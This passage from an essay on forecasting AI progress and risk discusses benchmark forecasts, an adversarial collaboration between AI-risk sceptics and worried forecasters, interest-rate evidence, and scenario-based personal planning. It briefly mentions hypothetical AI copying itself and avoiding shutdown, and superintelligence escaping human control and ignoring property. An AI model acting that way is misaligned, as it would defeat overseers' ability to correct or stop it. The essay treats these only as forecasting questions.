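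Accuracy about benchmarks may not carry over to larger questions, such as when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster progress on benchmarks. It also notes that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is far off, because they doubt that benchmarks measure how close it is. Their benchmark forecasts could be right even if their date is wrong, or the reverse.

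### What argument changes

If the choice between models matters so much, people with different models might learn something by arguing. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks. The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the project, and the worried group 31.

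In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group's median forecast of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their forecasts. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so they hadn't simply misunderstood each other.

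The sceptics and the worried group started from different reference classes. The sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. The worried group was also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps. When the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

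Yet both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave similar estimates of the chance that AI would seriously harm humanity over the next thousand years, at 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed. The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't be used to infer what experts in general believe, but it suggests that further debate won't quickly settle which model deserves more weight.

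### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake, so their behaviour might be better evidence than surveys. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed a test based on interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If nearly everyone expected this, borrowers would compete for scarce savings and push interest rates up. In the standard model,

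r = ρ + θg,

where r is the interest rate after inflation and g is the growth that people expect in their consumption. Their impatience is ρ, and θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1 per cent and θ is 1, expected growth of 2 per cent implies an interest rate of 3 per cent, and expected growth of 30 per cent implies 31 per cent.

Fear of superintelligence should have a similar effect, because people who expect to die soon also have little reason to save. But when Chow and his colleagues published their argument, the American government could borrow for 30 years at only about 1.5 per cent above inflation. They concluded that investors weren't expecting transformative AI, good or bad, within those 30 years.

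This test relies on people's ordinary wish to spread their spending over their lives, as they behave before any transition begins. That makes it more reliable than assuming they would behave the same way afterwards, though it still has several weaknesses.

Most people can't borrow against wealth they expect AI to bring them, since no bank would accept it as security. Professional investors could bet on higher interest rates instead, but they might have to wait years for other investors to agree with them. Those who expected a catastrophe might never be able to collect their winnings. Investors can also be slow to notice what is coming. American share prices reached a record high on 19 February 2020, after the coronavirus had spread to several countries.

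The formula also treats everyone as one average person. A worker who expects AI to enrich shareholders and take her job has a good reason to save more, and so does anyone who believes Rudolf's argument that today's wealth will permanently determine people's positions. More saving would push interest rates down.

Even if investors think about AI exactly as the formula assumes, the test can't detect a modest probability of explosive growth. Suppose superintelligence would raise annual growth from 2 per cent to 30 per cent for the last five of the next 30 years. Growth would then average 6.7 per cent, so investors who were certain of this would demand 7.7 per cent interest on a 30-year loan. Investors who gave it a 10 per cent chance would demand only about 3.5 per cent, half a percentage point more than if they ruled it out. Interest rates often move that much for other reasons. Low rates are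 therefore decent evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but they are compatible with the 5 per cent forecast from combining the two models.

In a 2025 working paper, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied changes in American bond yields, rather than their level, around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. By the formula, investors either lowered their expectations of growth, became less worried about catastrophe, or both. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each new model convinced investors that an explosion was nearer. But there were few releases, and a fall could also mean that investors had expected an even better model.

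### A forecast someone can use

To forecast whether her shares will still support her in 2045, the shareholder should first write down which trends, motives, institutions and actors she is assuming will stay the same.

She can then rank these assumptions by how much change each has survived, because her forecast can't be more reliable than the weakest assumption it needs. The assumption that past returns will continue is the least reliable, since the main American share index took 25 years to regain its 1929 peak. The enforcement of property rights survived that crash but not the Russian Revolution. People's wish to be rich survived both, but that wish alone won't earn her a return. Nothing has yet seriously tested the assumption that people will run the courts, so she can't use history to judge how much change it would survive. For that she needs a causal model of what the machines would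 want and be able to do.

She can also make separate forecasts for different conditions. Suppose she puts the chance of keeping her wealth at 90 per cent if superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2045. She puts it at 60 per cent if superintelligence has arrived and people control it, and at 10 per cent if they don't. If the three conditions have probabilities of 60, 25 and 15 per cent, her overall chance is

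0.6 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.705.

The separate estimates behind the 70 per cent matter more than the total. A friend who thinks machines would respect human property can object to the 10 per cent and accept the rest, whereas two people who exchange only their overall figures may never find out where they disagree.

Indicators with deadlines can help her decide when to change her mind. She might ask whether an AI company will double its pace of progress by the end of 2027 with the same staff and computers. If the chance of this is 40 per cent under the feedback model and 8 per cent under the continuity model, seeing it happen would raise her confidence in the feedback model from 10 to 36 per cent. If it didn't happen, her confidence should fall to just under 7 per cent. She should write these probabilities down beforehand, because afterwards she will be tempted to say that either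 model predicted the result.

Good indicators are hard to find. The adversarial collaboration looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring its two groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups. Indicators can also stop working, as the Census Bureau's question about AI did when the Bureau reworded it.

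Forecasters who name an early date could at least commit to predictions about what should happen before then. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wishes it had been more precise and had included intermediate steps. Redwood gives a more exact version of the prediction about a 6 per cent chance of coming true. The *AI 2027* forecasters revise their dates as evidence comes in. Their original model relied on the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also considers revenue and how much AI speeds up work, and moves their dates slightly earlier.

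Finally, she can look for a plan that does reasonably well whichever model is right. Suppose she scores her possible futures out of ten. If she saves for retirement, she scores 8 if property survives and 2 if machines ignore it. If she spends everything now, she scores 2 if property survives and 4 if machines ignore it. If p is the chance that machines ignore property, saving scores 8 − 6p on average and spending scores 2 + 2p. Saving is therefore better as long as p is below three quarters, so she doesn't have to know whether p is 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

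Governments face some choices like this. Requiring AI companies to report how fast their internal research is going would be a small burden if progress stayed ordinary, and would give valuable warning if it didn't. Halting the largest training runs for five years is a harder choice. It might prevent a disaster under the feedback model, but under the continuity model it would needlessly delay useful medicines and products. A government considering a halt has to decide how much confidence to put in each model.

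### Why the scores come too late

Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, so after a year we can tell the good ones from the bad. But the transition to superintelligence would happen at most once. Whether or not it happens by 2055, someone who gave it a 5 per cent chance and someone who gave it 40 per cent can both say the result was consistent with their forecast.

Forecasts of catastrophe are harder still to score, because the most informative outcome might leave nobody alive to score them. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group gave existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20 per cent chance and the sceptics gave it 0.12 per cent. If it happens, the worried group will have given the outcome about 167 times the probability that the sceptics did. If it doesn't, the sceptics will have given the outcome only 1.25 times the probability that the worried group did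 (99.88 per cent against 80 per cent), which would be weak evidence in 2100 about which group had reasoned better.

In the 2022 tournament, people's short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on the risks to humanity this century, so trusting whoever does best on nearer questions does little to settle how large those risks are. This may change as more answers come in, but even the nearer questions can depend on somebody's judgement. One question due for an answer in 2030 is whether Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.
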